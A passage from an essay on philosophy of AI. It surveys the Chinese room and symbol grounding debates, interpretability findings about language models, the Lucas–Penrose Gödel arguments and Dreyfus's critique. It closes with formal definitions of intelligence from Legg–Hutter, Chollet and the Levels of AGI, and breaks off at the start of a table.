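The other-minds reply is that we know only from their behaviour that other people understand Chinese, so we should accept the same evidence from a computer. It challenges Searle's right to apply premise 2 to other people but not to a machine that behaves the same way, though it doesn't directly deny any of the premises. Searle answered that the issue is what we attribute to people, not how we know they have it, and that the room shows a program can produce the behaviour without the understanding. Someone who accepts the systems reply will not think the room shows this. Searle agreed that we would attribute a mind to a robot that behaved just like a person, until we found out it was running a program.

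### From symbols to the world

Searle thought no computer program could overcome the problem, but the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thought engineers could solve it by connecting symbols to perception. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how symbols could have meaning for a system itself, rather than only for the people who interpret them. He imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every definition leads to more symbols the learner doesn't know.

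*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad was criticising only symbolic AI, which works with explicit symbols and rules, whereas Searle meant his argument to cover neural networks too. Harnad's solution was a hybrid of symbolic AI and neural networks. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains that the system would first form "iconic" representations, analogue copies of its sensory input that let it judge whether two inputs are alike. It would then reduce these to "categorical" representations, which keep only what identifies a category, such as horses. The names of these categories would be its first grounded symbols, and it could combine them to define others. For example, it could learn "zebra" as a horse with stripes without ever having seen a zebra.

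Harnad therefore wanted a stricter test than Turing's. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), he distinguishes a machine that matches people in conversation from one that also matches what they can do with their senses and bodies, and connects its words to those abilities. Even the second machine might not satisfy him completely, because he has argued that a robot with grounded symbols could still lack the feeling of understanding.

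The computational linguists Bender and Koller applied the grounding problem to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They defined meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is something a speaker can use it to communicate. Understanding an expression means working out *i* from *e*. They argued that because text contains only the expressions, a system trained on text alone cannot learn what the expressions are paired with.

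Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. It gets through small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say such things, and A reads meaning into the reply. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would fail here, because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" to anything in the world.

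Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. One of its answers was to punch the bear and run to the store. GPT-2 also failed to complete "Three plus five equals" correctly in five attempts, and they argued that the problem was beyond any model trained only on text. They were wrong about this, since by 2020 GPT-3, also trained only to predict text, could reliably add two-digit numbers. This need not refute their main argument, because the rules of addition are relations between symbols, and a system could learn them without connecting "three" to three coconuts. But the error shows how hard it is to tell in advance what a system can learn from text.

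The argument also covers fewer systems than Searle's. Bender and Koller accepted that a model might learn some meaning if its training data included photographs linked to text, or computer programs with their inputs and outputs. Many current models learn from images, and developers reward them for writing programs that work, so the octopus no longer represents them accurately. Searle would not accept this exception, because he thought images reach a computer as more symbols.

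### Meaning as a network of relations

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, rejected the assumption that words get their meaning from the objects they refer to. "Justice" has no object to point to, and "perpetual motion machine" can't have one. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" doesn't depend on particular objects. People would recognise a stamp made of glass, or one bigger than a house, because they know that a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered. On this view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, a word's meaning lies mainly in how its concept relates to others.

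If meaning depends on how a model's internal states relate to one another, then finding out whether a model has meanings requires examining those relations, not just knowing that it trained on text. Piantadosi and Hill thought text could teach a model these relations because people's concepts shaped the text. They compared this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. As evidence, they cited models that recovered much of the structure of human colour judgments from text, and programs that matched words across languages without being given any translations.

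Piantadosi and Hill did not claim that models have everything a person has. The octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, including what one looks like. But people had a meaningful concept of water before anyone knew that it was H₂O, and learning its composition made the concept richer. They think senses would improve a model's concepts in the same way.

This theory contradicts premise 3, at least if the right relations between a program's states count as semantics. Searle's best answer is that relations don't determine what symbols are about. In a passage reproduced in MIT's *Is the brain's mind a computer program?* (2015), he imagines getting bored in the room and deciding to treat the Chinese symbols as chess moves, while someone at the window might treat them as predictions about the stock market. He argues that nothing in the symbols makes one reading correct.

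Other speakers can fix what a word refers to. People can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him, because they belong to a community that has long used the name. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that a language model may inherit reference from its training text in much the same way. However, inheriting reference may require too little to show understanding. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that even n-gram models, which merely choose each word according to how often it followed the previous few, produce meaningful text.

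In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. In one reply the paper describes, Ellie Pavlick argues that researchers should settle the question by studying what models represent.

### What researchers find inside models

Board games suit this kind of study because researchers know exactly what a model should represent. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The researchers trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game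 was only a list of squares, such as E6, and the model never received the rules or a picture of the board.

After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check whether it had memorised the games, the researchers picked one of the four possible first moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. When they tested this copy on games that began with that move, its error rate was only 0.02%.

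They then trained a "probe", a small separate network that takes the model's internal activity as input and predicts whether each square is empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong for only 1.7% of squares. A similar probe on an untrained copy of the model was wrong for about 26%, so the best probe's accuracy could not have come from the probe alone. Simpler, linear probes had error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later explained that this was because the model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. A linear probe trained to predict whose disc is on each square can read the board.

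A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Li and colleagues therefore altered the model's activity mid-game until the probe's output showed one disc in the other colour. They had to repeat the change in each later layer, because those layers could otherwise restore the original position from earlier activity. The model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for positions that no real game could reach, so the model can't have relied on memorised games that were similar.

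These results support Piantadosi and Hill. The model learned relations between moves that match the structure of a board it had never seen, and it used them to choose its next move. The results also make Searle's point about chess and the stock market less convincing. An observer can't read just any meaning into the activity that represents E6, because changing that activity has the effects that changing a disc on E6 would have. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as ideally a "homomorphism", a mapping that preserves structure. But a structure can match more than one thing. The same activity would match a game played with pebbles on sand, and nothing inside the model determines which game it represents.

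Othello is also much simpler than the world that people write about. The list of moves determines the position of every disc, while text leaves out most facts about the situations it describes. The experiment therefore shows that a model can recover a hidden world from sequences of symbols, but it does not show how often models trained on ordinary text do so.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for comparable structure in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. They replaced parts of the model with a substitute that is easier to interpret, made of "features" that tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as rabbits. They traced how features affected each other as the model answered a prompt, then tested what they found by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

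In one prompt, the researchers asked for a rhyming couplet and gave a first line ending in "grab it". The model completed it with a line ending in "rabbit". The "rabbit" feature was already active before the model wrote the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line ending in "green". The model had therefore chosen an ending in advance and written towards it, even though it was originally trained to predict one token at a time. Piantadosi and Hill had guessed in 2022 that models probably planned in a similar way. The finding is evidence that a model can aim at something beyond its next word. But choosing a rhyme falls well short of what Bender and Koller mean by communicative intent, which involves wanting to tell somebody something.

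The researchers also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Some features depended on the language, but the model used the same features in all three for smallness and for the idea of an opposite. When the researchers replaced the "opposite" features with a "synonym" feature taken from an English prompt, the model gave a word similar to "small" in each language. This supports Piantadosi and Hill more than the rhymes do, because it is direct evidence of a concept whose role doesn't depend on a particular word. The model also connects Chinese and English words to the same internal state, whereas the man in Searle's room has no link between the Chinese symbol for "hamburger" and the English word he understands.

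The method has serious limits. The substitute only approximates the original model, and the researchers said it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also had to name the features themselves, based on the text that activated each one. The interventions show that particular features affected particular answers, but not that the model works this way in general.

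Searle could accept all these findings and still deny that the models understand anything. The man in the room could do a model's arithmetic by hand, including the steps that represent a disc on E6 or the idea of smallness, without learning Othello or Chinese. On Searle's view, no discovery about a model's computations could show that they produce understanding, because the man could carry out those computations too. Piantadosi and Hill's view is easier to test. Researchers would have had evidence against it if they had found that a model's Chinese and English words shared no internal states, or that changing a model's map of the board did not change its moves.

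## The case that minds exceed any formal system

Searle allowed that a computer might one day behave exactly like a person. The Oxford philosopher John Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose denied it. They used a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 to argue that people can recognise mathematical truths that a computer can't prove. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus also thought computers would fall short of people, but in everyday skills such as driving and conversation.

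### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference so explicit that a machine can check whether a list of formulas is a proof. One example is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In standard logic a contradiction implies every statement, so an inconsistent system proves everything, including that 0 equals 1.

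Gödel's first incompleteness theorem covers every consistent formal system that contains basic arithmetic, with addition and multiplication. Any such system has a statement in its language that it can neither prove nor disprove. Gödel's proof assumed slightly more than consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936. Systems that don't meet the conditions can be complete. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) gives the example of Euclidean geometry, which has a complete set of axioms.

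Gödel assigned a number to every formula and every list of formulas. The statement that a list proves a formula then becomes a statement about two numbers, which the system can express. He used this to construct a sentence, G, which states that no number encodes a proof of G. If the system proved G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore can't prove G. Since that is what G states, G is true.

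Using part of this reasoning, the system can prove "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued as follows:

1. A computer applies definite rules to definite starting information. It therefore corresponds to a formal system, and the statements it can produce as true are that system's theorems.
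2. If the computer is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a Gödel sentence that it can't produce as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that this sentence is true.
4. Therefore the person can do something the computer can't, and the computer is not a complete model of the person's mind.

An engineer could add the Gödel sentence to the computer's axioms, but the improved computer would have a new Gödel sentence of its own. The engineer could then program the computer to keep adding its Gödel sentences forever. Lucas replied that the computer would still be following a finite rule, so it would still have a Gödel sentence that the rule never reached. He accepted that a computer might imitate any particular thing a mind does, but claimed that no single computer could imitate all of them.

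Turing had considered a similar objection in 1950, based on his own theorem about computers that answer yes-or-no questions. For any such computer, one can describe a second machine, related to the first in a particular way, and ask the first whether the second will ever answer "Yes" to anything. The first will answer wrongly or never answer. Turing replied that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that outwitting one machine does not mean outwitting all machines at once.

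Lucas had a good answer to the last point. Anyone who says the mind is a machine is saying that it is one particular machine, so Lucas only had to beat that one. But this didn't answer Turing's main reply, because Lucas still had to show that a person can see the truth of any machine's Gödel sentence.

### Knowing that the machine is consistent

Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if the system is consistent, and a computer can prove that too. Natarajan Shankar had a computer check a proof of the first incompleteness theorem in 1986. To conclude that G is true, a person must also know that the system is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960 to an earlier version of the argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman.

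Most mathematicians are confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but other systems are much harder to judge. Koellner's example is Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, added as an axiom. That system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true, so in 2018 nobody knew whether it was consistent. More generally, someone who could tell whether any given system was consistent could also tell whether any given computation would run for ever, which Turing proved no computer can do. Anyone who assumes that people have this ability is therefore assuming what Lucas set out to prove.

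Lucas's argument also requires people to be consistent. Putnam suggested to him in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent machine can produce every statement, including its own Gödel sentence, so the theorem would not distinguish it from a person. Lucas replied that people's contradictions are mistakes, like a machine's occasional malfunctions. He argued that people withdraw a claim when they notice a contradiction, whereas someone content to contradict himself would be willing to say anything.

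He also considered a machine with a rule that masks its inconsistency, such as rejecting the longer of two proofs whenever their conclusions conflict. He thought this was too arbitrary to resemble a mind, because the machine would accept a form of argument in one case and reject it in another only to avoid a contradiction.

This shows that people try to be consistent, but not that they succeed. Lucas himself mentioned that naive set theory, which was deeply rooted in common sense, turned out to be contradictory. A machine can also correct itself. In a 1947 lecture, Turing said that the theorems don't show how intelligent a machine can be if it isn't expected to be infallible. Lucas thought that a fallible, self-correcting machine would still have a Gödel sentence. But to use that sentence against the machine, a person would have to work out which of the machine's statements would survive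 all correction, and then know that those statements were consistent.

### A machine that doesn't know its own program

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf worked out what Gödel's theorems do imply about minds, in an essay first published in 1967. Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, supposed that three things were true of some particular program:

1. I can prove that the program contains basic arithmetic.
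2. I can prove that everything it proves is something I can prove.
3. It can prove everything that I can prove, along with everything that follows logically from it.

Benacerraf assumed, as Lucas had, that whatever a person can prove is true. So everything I can prove is consistent, and I have just proved this. By the second supposition, I can then prove that the program is consistent. By the third, the program can prove it too. But a program that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, which contradicts the assumption that I prove only truths.

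Lucas would reject the third supposition and conclude that people can prove more than any machine. Benacerraf pointed out that the contradiction only shows that the three suppositions can't all be true. A person might be a machine whose program is too complex for that person to discover. Even a person given a copy of their program could not prove both that it contained arithmetic and that they could prove everything it could. Benacerraf concluded that if he was a machine, he could not obey Socrates' command to know himself.

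Lucas (1968), in *Satan stultified*, answered that he had never offered a direct proof. He called his argument "a schema of disproof" that works against any particular version of mechanism, the view that the mind is a machine. The mechanist must first name a program. The argument works against a mechanist who does so and vouches for the program's consistency, but a mechanist can instead claim that some program matches the mind and admit to not knowing which.

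Gödel had been more cautious than Lucas. He concluded that either no machine can match the mathematical output of the human mind, or there are mathematical truths that people can never prove. He believed the first alternative but didn't think he had proved it. Koellner describes a formal framework in which Gödel's either-or conclusion is a theorem. The framework concerns an idealised mind that proves only truths and knows every truth of logic, including those too long for any real person to read. This idealisation favours Lucas's argument, because the more the mind can prove, the easier it should be to show that no machine can match it. William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson established which claims are compatible with the framework's axioms.

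| Claim about the idealised mind | Compatible with the axioms? |
|---|---|
| Some machine proves exactly the statements that the mind can prove | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| The mind knows that some machine does this | Yes (Carlson) |
| There is a particular machine that the mind knows does this | No (Reinhardt) |

The last two claims are easy to confuse. Someone can know that a lottery has a winning ticket without knowing which ticket it is. Similarly, a mind could know that it was a machine without knowing which machine. Because the first claim is compatible with the axioms, the axioms cannot prove that the mind is not a machine. Lucas would need a further assumption, and Koellner could not find one in Lucas's work. Even the ban on knowing which machine one is applies only to mathematical proof. The philosopher Shapiro (2006), in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, notes that a person could still have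 very good inductive evidence of being a particular machine.

### Penrose's version

Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He concluded that mathematicians do not discover truths by using "a knowably sound algorithm", where "sound" means that it produces only truths. Koellner agrees that this follows from Gödel's theorems, but the word "knowably" leaves open the possibility that Benacerraf described. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose added a second argument meant to rule out that possibility. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers found this argument much more interesting than the first.

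Penrose (1996) restated the argument in a reply to critics. Suppose I wonder whether a formal system F captures every method of proof available to people. If it did, F would be sound, because I trust those methods. Now add to F the statement "I am F", meaning that F captures all those methods, and call the larger system F′. If I am F, the added statement is true, so F′ is sound too. The Gödel sentence of F′ would then be true, and F′ could not prove it. But I have just derived that sentence from the supposition that I am F, and F′ should be able to derive whatever I can derive from that supposition. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

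If this works, I don't need to know in advance that F is sound, because its soundness follows from the supposition. Chalmers objected that the contradiction comes from assuming that we know we are sound. That assumption causes trouble for any reasoner, machine or not, so the contradiction is no evidence that we aren't machines. Penrose replied that the trouble arises only if the reasoner may make claims about anything, and that a reasoner can safely trust itself if it asserts only that particular computations never stop. In a sequel to his 2018 paper, Koellner analysed the argument using a notion of truth that applies to statements about truth itself, which is where paradoxes such as "this sentence is false" arise. He found that the argument also fails under that notion.

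Putnam reviewed Penrose's book for the American Mathematical Society in *Shadows of the mind* (1995) and objected that a program that matched the human mind might be too long for any person to survey. Nobody could then prove the program consistent, and our failure to do so would not distinguish us from the machine. Other critics made the same objection, and Penrose answered them in 1996. He agreed that the finished program might be unimaginably complicated but said the methods for building it would be knowable, since otherwise there would be no point in trying to build AI. He thought anyone who knew those methods could construct the corresponding formal system and apply Gödel's theorem to it.

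Language models are a good test of this reply, because their developers know the training method in full. That knowledge doesn't tell them whether everything a model asserts is true, or even consistent. So although they could write down the model's arithmetic as a formal system, they couldn't assert its Gödel sentence.

Penrose also doubted that evolution could have produced an unknowable algorithm for advanced mathematics, because such mathematics was of no use to our remote ancestors. He thought natural selection had favoured a general capacity for understanding, which he believed no computer could have. But a computational general capacity could have been just as useful to our ancestors, and their descendants could have applied it to mathematics in the same way. Penrose also said that mathematicians' mistakes can be corrected and that his argument concerned the ideal they aim at. He accepted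 that unsound reasoning and unknowable algorithms were "logical possibilities" and asked whether they were plausible. That is a reasonable question, but it means his argument depends on a judgment of plausibility and is no longer a proof.

### What AI's proofs show

AI systems now find proofs that had eluded mathematicians for decades, and programs such as Lean check them line by line. These proofs don't refute Lucas, who expected machines to outdo people at nearly everything and claimed only that each machine would fail to prove at least one truth. Lean's logic is a formal system, so a machine can in principle find any proof that Lean accepts. If that logic is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence that Lean can't prove, however many other theorems AI proves with it.

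Penrose made predictions that are easier to test. He wrote in 1996 that he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could produce the "easy-flowing intelligent-sounding dialogue" of a robot in his book. He expected that careful questioning would usually expose a computer that lacked genuine understanding. Language models now hold such conversations, and GPT-4.5 passed for human in Jones and Bergen's five-minute tests. Penrose could answer that the questioning was not careful enough. Still, if good mathematics and fluent conversation required conscious understanding, as he believed, machines should be much worse at both than they are.

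### Dreyfus on skill and relevance

Turing also discussed a less technical objection, that people can't be machines because no set of rules covers everything they do. A driver can follow the rule to stop at red and go at green, but a fault might turn on both lights at once. Stopping may seem safest, but it could cause further difficulty. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules for every case. He replied that the objection confuses "rules of conduct", which a person can consciously follow, with "laws of behaviour", which are laws of nature that apply to the body. A person might have no complete set of rules to follow and still be governed by such laws. Observing a person's behaviour could not rule these laws out. As an example, Turing had written a small program that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its replies to new numbers from the replies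 they had already seen.

Dreyfus accepted that the body obeys physical laws, but he argued that AI researchers needed a different kind of rule, about things like hamburgers, chairs and traffic, and that no such rules could capture what people know. He made this case in *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972 and revised it in 1979 and 1992. He drew much of it from the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that people usually deal with the world through practical skill, without forming a theory of it.

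In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described how people acquire skills. A learner driver changes gear when the speedometer reaches a certain number. With experience, drivers start to use the sound of the engine as well, and an expert changes gear when it feels right. The brothers believed that experts no longer followed rules, whereas many AI researchers thought they still did so unconsciously. As evidence, the brothers had the chess master Julio Kaplan add up numbers he heard at a rate of about one per second while he played games at five seconds a move. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that Kaplan didn't need conscious calculation to play well, but it doesn't rule out unconscious calculation.

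Dreyfus thought AI research rested on four assumptions. The biological assumption was that the brain works like a digital computer, with neurons as on-off switches. He thought the evidence pointed to a more continuous process, in which the timing and rate of signals matter. The psychological assumption was that the mind works by applying rules to pieces of information, however the brain works. Dreyfus argued that neither experiments nor people's own experience of skilled action supported this.

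The epistemological assumption was weaker: researchers can write rules that reproduce intelligent behaviour, even if people don't follow those rules. Equations describe the orbits of planets, for example, though planets don't solve them. Dreyfus objected that someone has to judge when a rule applies. If a second rule settles that, someone has to judge when the second rule applies, and so on. He thought people escape this regress because they are already in a situation and have a sense of what it calls for.

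The ontological assumption was that the world consists of separate facts, each of which makes sense outside any situation. Dreyfus thought this was the deepest mistake. To know what a chair is, a person has to know how bodies bend, why people get tired and what goes on at tables and desks. He doubted that anyone could list all this, because understanding each item would require the same kind of background.

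AI researchers had run into a related difficulty. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to prove by logic that someone who looks up a telephone number can then make a call. They had to add a statement that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up the number. With *n* actions and *m* changeable facts, a programmer might need as many as *n* × *m* statements about what stays the same. McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem. Logicians have since found compact ways to state that everything stays the same unless an action changes it. Philosophers use the same name for the broader problem of how a system can tell which of the many things it knows are relevant now without checking them all. Dreyfus thought this problem was insoluble for a system that begins with a list of facts.

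Dreyfus applied the point to Schank's program for understanding restaurant stories. Using questions he credited to Searle, he asked whether the waitress was wearing clothes and whether the customer ate with his mouth or his ear. Stories don't mention such things, and a program that can't answer seems to have got its other answers by a trick. Programmers could add these facts, but there would always be more to add. The history of rule-based AI largely supports Dreyfus. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began a project called Cyc to write down common sense by hand, and after decades of work and millions of entries it had not produced general intelligence.

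### Systems that learn

Current language models answer the questions about the waitress easily, though nobody gave them a rule about waitresses' clothes. This counts against any claim that computers can't acquire such knowledge, but it fits Dreyfus's claim that programmers can't supply it as rules. A neural network follows rules of arithmetic, but those are closer to Turing's laws of behaviour than to his rules of conduct.

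Dreyfus saw this difference early. He and his brother Stuart wrote in 1988 that if neural networks succeeded, researchers would have to give up the belief that intelligent behaviour requires a formal theory of the world. The 1992 edition of his book treated networks as a more serious prospect than rule-based AI, but he objected that any set of examples fits many patterns, and a network may generalise from one that no person would pick. The brothers told a story in which the US Army had trained a network to spot tanks among trees, but it had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. The story is probably a legend, but John Zech and colleagues found a real case in 2018. Networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital an image came from, and they often did worse on images from other hospitals.

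Dreyfus concluded that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their sense of what matters, which would require a similar body, needs and upbringing. In a 2007 paper on Heidegger-inspired AI, he still argued that programmers would have to include a model of a body very much like ours. The best reply is that human writing reflects what people notice and care about, so a network can learn much of this from text. The success of language models strongly supports this reply, at least for tasks that people carry out in words. It is much weaker evidence about physical skills, because a system that can explain how to ride a bicycle may be unable to ride one.

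Neural networks have also given Dreyfus's opponents some support. He thought skilled action generally did not rely on an internal picture of the world. Othello-GPT was given neither the rules nor a board, yet it formed an internal map of the board and used it to choose its moves. Dreyfus was still right that programmers didn't have to write such a representation.

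## Definitions that separate narrow from general intelligence

In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics on one test of general intelligence and zero for storing new long-term memories. Penrose and Dreyfus had predicted that computers would fall short of human intelligence. Judging that prediction against a result like this requires deciding which abilities count and how to combine them. Some researchers define general intelligence by what a system can do and others by how efficiently it learns, while OpenAI defines it by the work a system could take over.

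### Reward across all environments

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, including a person or an animal. An environment is anything that responds to those actions with observations and rewards. In one example, the agent earns a dollar for correctly guessing how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins. The best strategy with fair coins is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

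Legg and Hutter turned this definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and earlier actions.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
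- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the "reference machine".
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 for the fifth, but 10 is the correct answer on intelligence tests because its rule is simpler.

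Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits and therefore weights of 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that earns 1 in the simpler environment and 0 in the other scores 0.125. A generalist that earns 0.7 in both scores 0.7 × (0.125 + 0.03125), or 0.109, so the specialist wins. The generalist would need to earn 0.8 in both to tie. If we add a 4-bit environment where the specialist earns 0 and the generalist earns 0.7, the generalist wins with 0.153.

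The formula therefore favors breadth only if the environments where the specialist fails carry enough weight. For Deep Blue they do, because chess is a fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue gets little reward in any other. Legg and Hutter argued that it would score below a very basic learner that records which actions have brought reward, repeats the best one 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. The definition has no threshold above which an agent counts as general, but a high score requires doing well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones.

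*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that, under this weighting, environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, even though almost all environments are more complex. An agent could therefore master many of the complicated tasks that people care about and barely raise its score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

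Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can compute K for every environment. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and some of those may run for ever without anyone being able to prove it. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) proposed a way to estimate the score but acknowledged that turning it into a practical test was "not straightforward".

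The score also depends on the reference machine. Switching machines changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expected to be small for any reasonable machine. But K is an exponent, so a difference of 10 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that for any strategy a computer can follow, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives that strategy a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. On such a machine, a very short program describes a world that gives zero reward forever to any agent that departs from the strategy. These machines are arguably contrived, but nobody has found an agreed way to identify the natural ones.

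Leike and Hutter also showed that an agent can score well by memory alone. The agent with the highest score, called AIXI, considers every possible environment and chooses the action with the best expected reward. No computer can run it, but a table listing its first several moves in every situation would score almost as well if later rewards counted for little. Such a table works like Block's look-up machine, except that it earns rewards instead of holding a conversation. The formula is still useful for stating what "more intelligent" could mean in theory. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it this way, treating AI progress as a rise in a hypothetical Legg-Hutter score.

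### Efficiency at learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. He argued that skill alone is not a sign of intelligence, because developers can produce any level of skill at a task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. A look-up table therefore gets no credit under his definition. If two systems begin with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

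Chollet distinguished the learner from its product. A training algorithm that can learn many games may have some intelligence. He called the finished network that plays one of those games a "skill program", which has skill but no intelligence.

For a single task, the learner's score is roughly:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the share of a good solution that the learner already contained before training. Experience is the new and relevant information the learner received during training, so repeating a lesson it has already absorbed adds nothing. Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much of a good solution is still missing given both the untrained learner and the simplest program that handles the training cases perfectly.

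Chollet illustrated generalisation difficulty with points on a line. The training cases are −0.75, labelled false, and 0.15, labelled true. The rule "true if the number is above zero" fits both, but it fails on a new point at −0.1, whose correct label is true. A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. If the simplest rule that fit the training cases had also labelled the new point correctly, the generalisation difficulty would have been zero, and the task would have added nothing to the learner's score.

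Suppose two learners both start with priors of 0.1 and reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. One needs experience of 0.4 and scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4), or 1. The other needs experience of 0.9 and scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9), or 0.5. The first is twice as intelligent on this task, even though their skill is the same. The full formula averages over the ways training could go, multiplies each task's score by the value the evaluator places on that task, and then averages over a chosen range of tasks.

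Chollet calls an AI general if it can handle a range of tasks comparable to a human's. He objected to Legg and Hutter's attempt to rank all agents on one absolute scale, because he thought human tasks were the only range that researchers could meaningfully assess. A fair comparison also needs a fixed standard of skill and similar priors. He took the human priors from a theory in developmental psychology that people are born with basic assumptions about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and geometry. He then designed ARC, a set of puzzles with coloured grids, to require no other knowledge.

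The denominator, which combines priors and experience, is hard to measure in practice. Chollet defined both by the lengths of shortest programs, so, like Legg and Hutter's K, they cannot be computed exactly. He accepted that it was generally impractical to quantify everything a system already knows and recommended comparing only systems with similar priors. That excludes comparing a person with a language model trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. ARC avoids part of the problem by using new puzzles, but it can test only a small part of the range of human abilities.

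The definition also has the odd implication that a machine that could do every human job from its first day, without learning anything, would score close to zero. Chollet accepts this because he distinguishes skill from intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) agrees that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive idea reduces to it. Such a machine would also matter greatly to anyone whose job it could do. Chollet's best reply is that jobs change and new ones appear, so no machine could be prepared for everything in advance, and one with a broad range would also have to be a good learner.

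### Levels of depth and breadth

Legg later co-wrote *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that defined AGI by comparison with people. The paper reviewed nine earlier definitions and proposed "Levels of AGI", which rate systems by performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, and by generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it does that well. Under this definition, how a system does a task is irrelevant, so AGI needs neither consciousness nor human-like understanding. The definition also leaves out physical tasks but requires "metacognitive" abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.

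The table gives the standard for each level, with their examples from September 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
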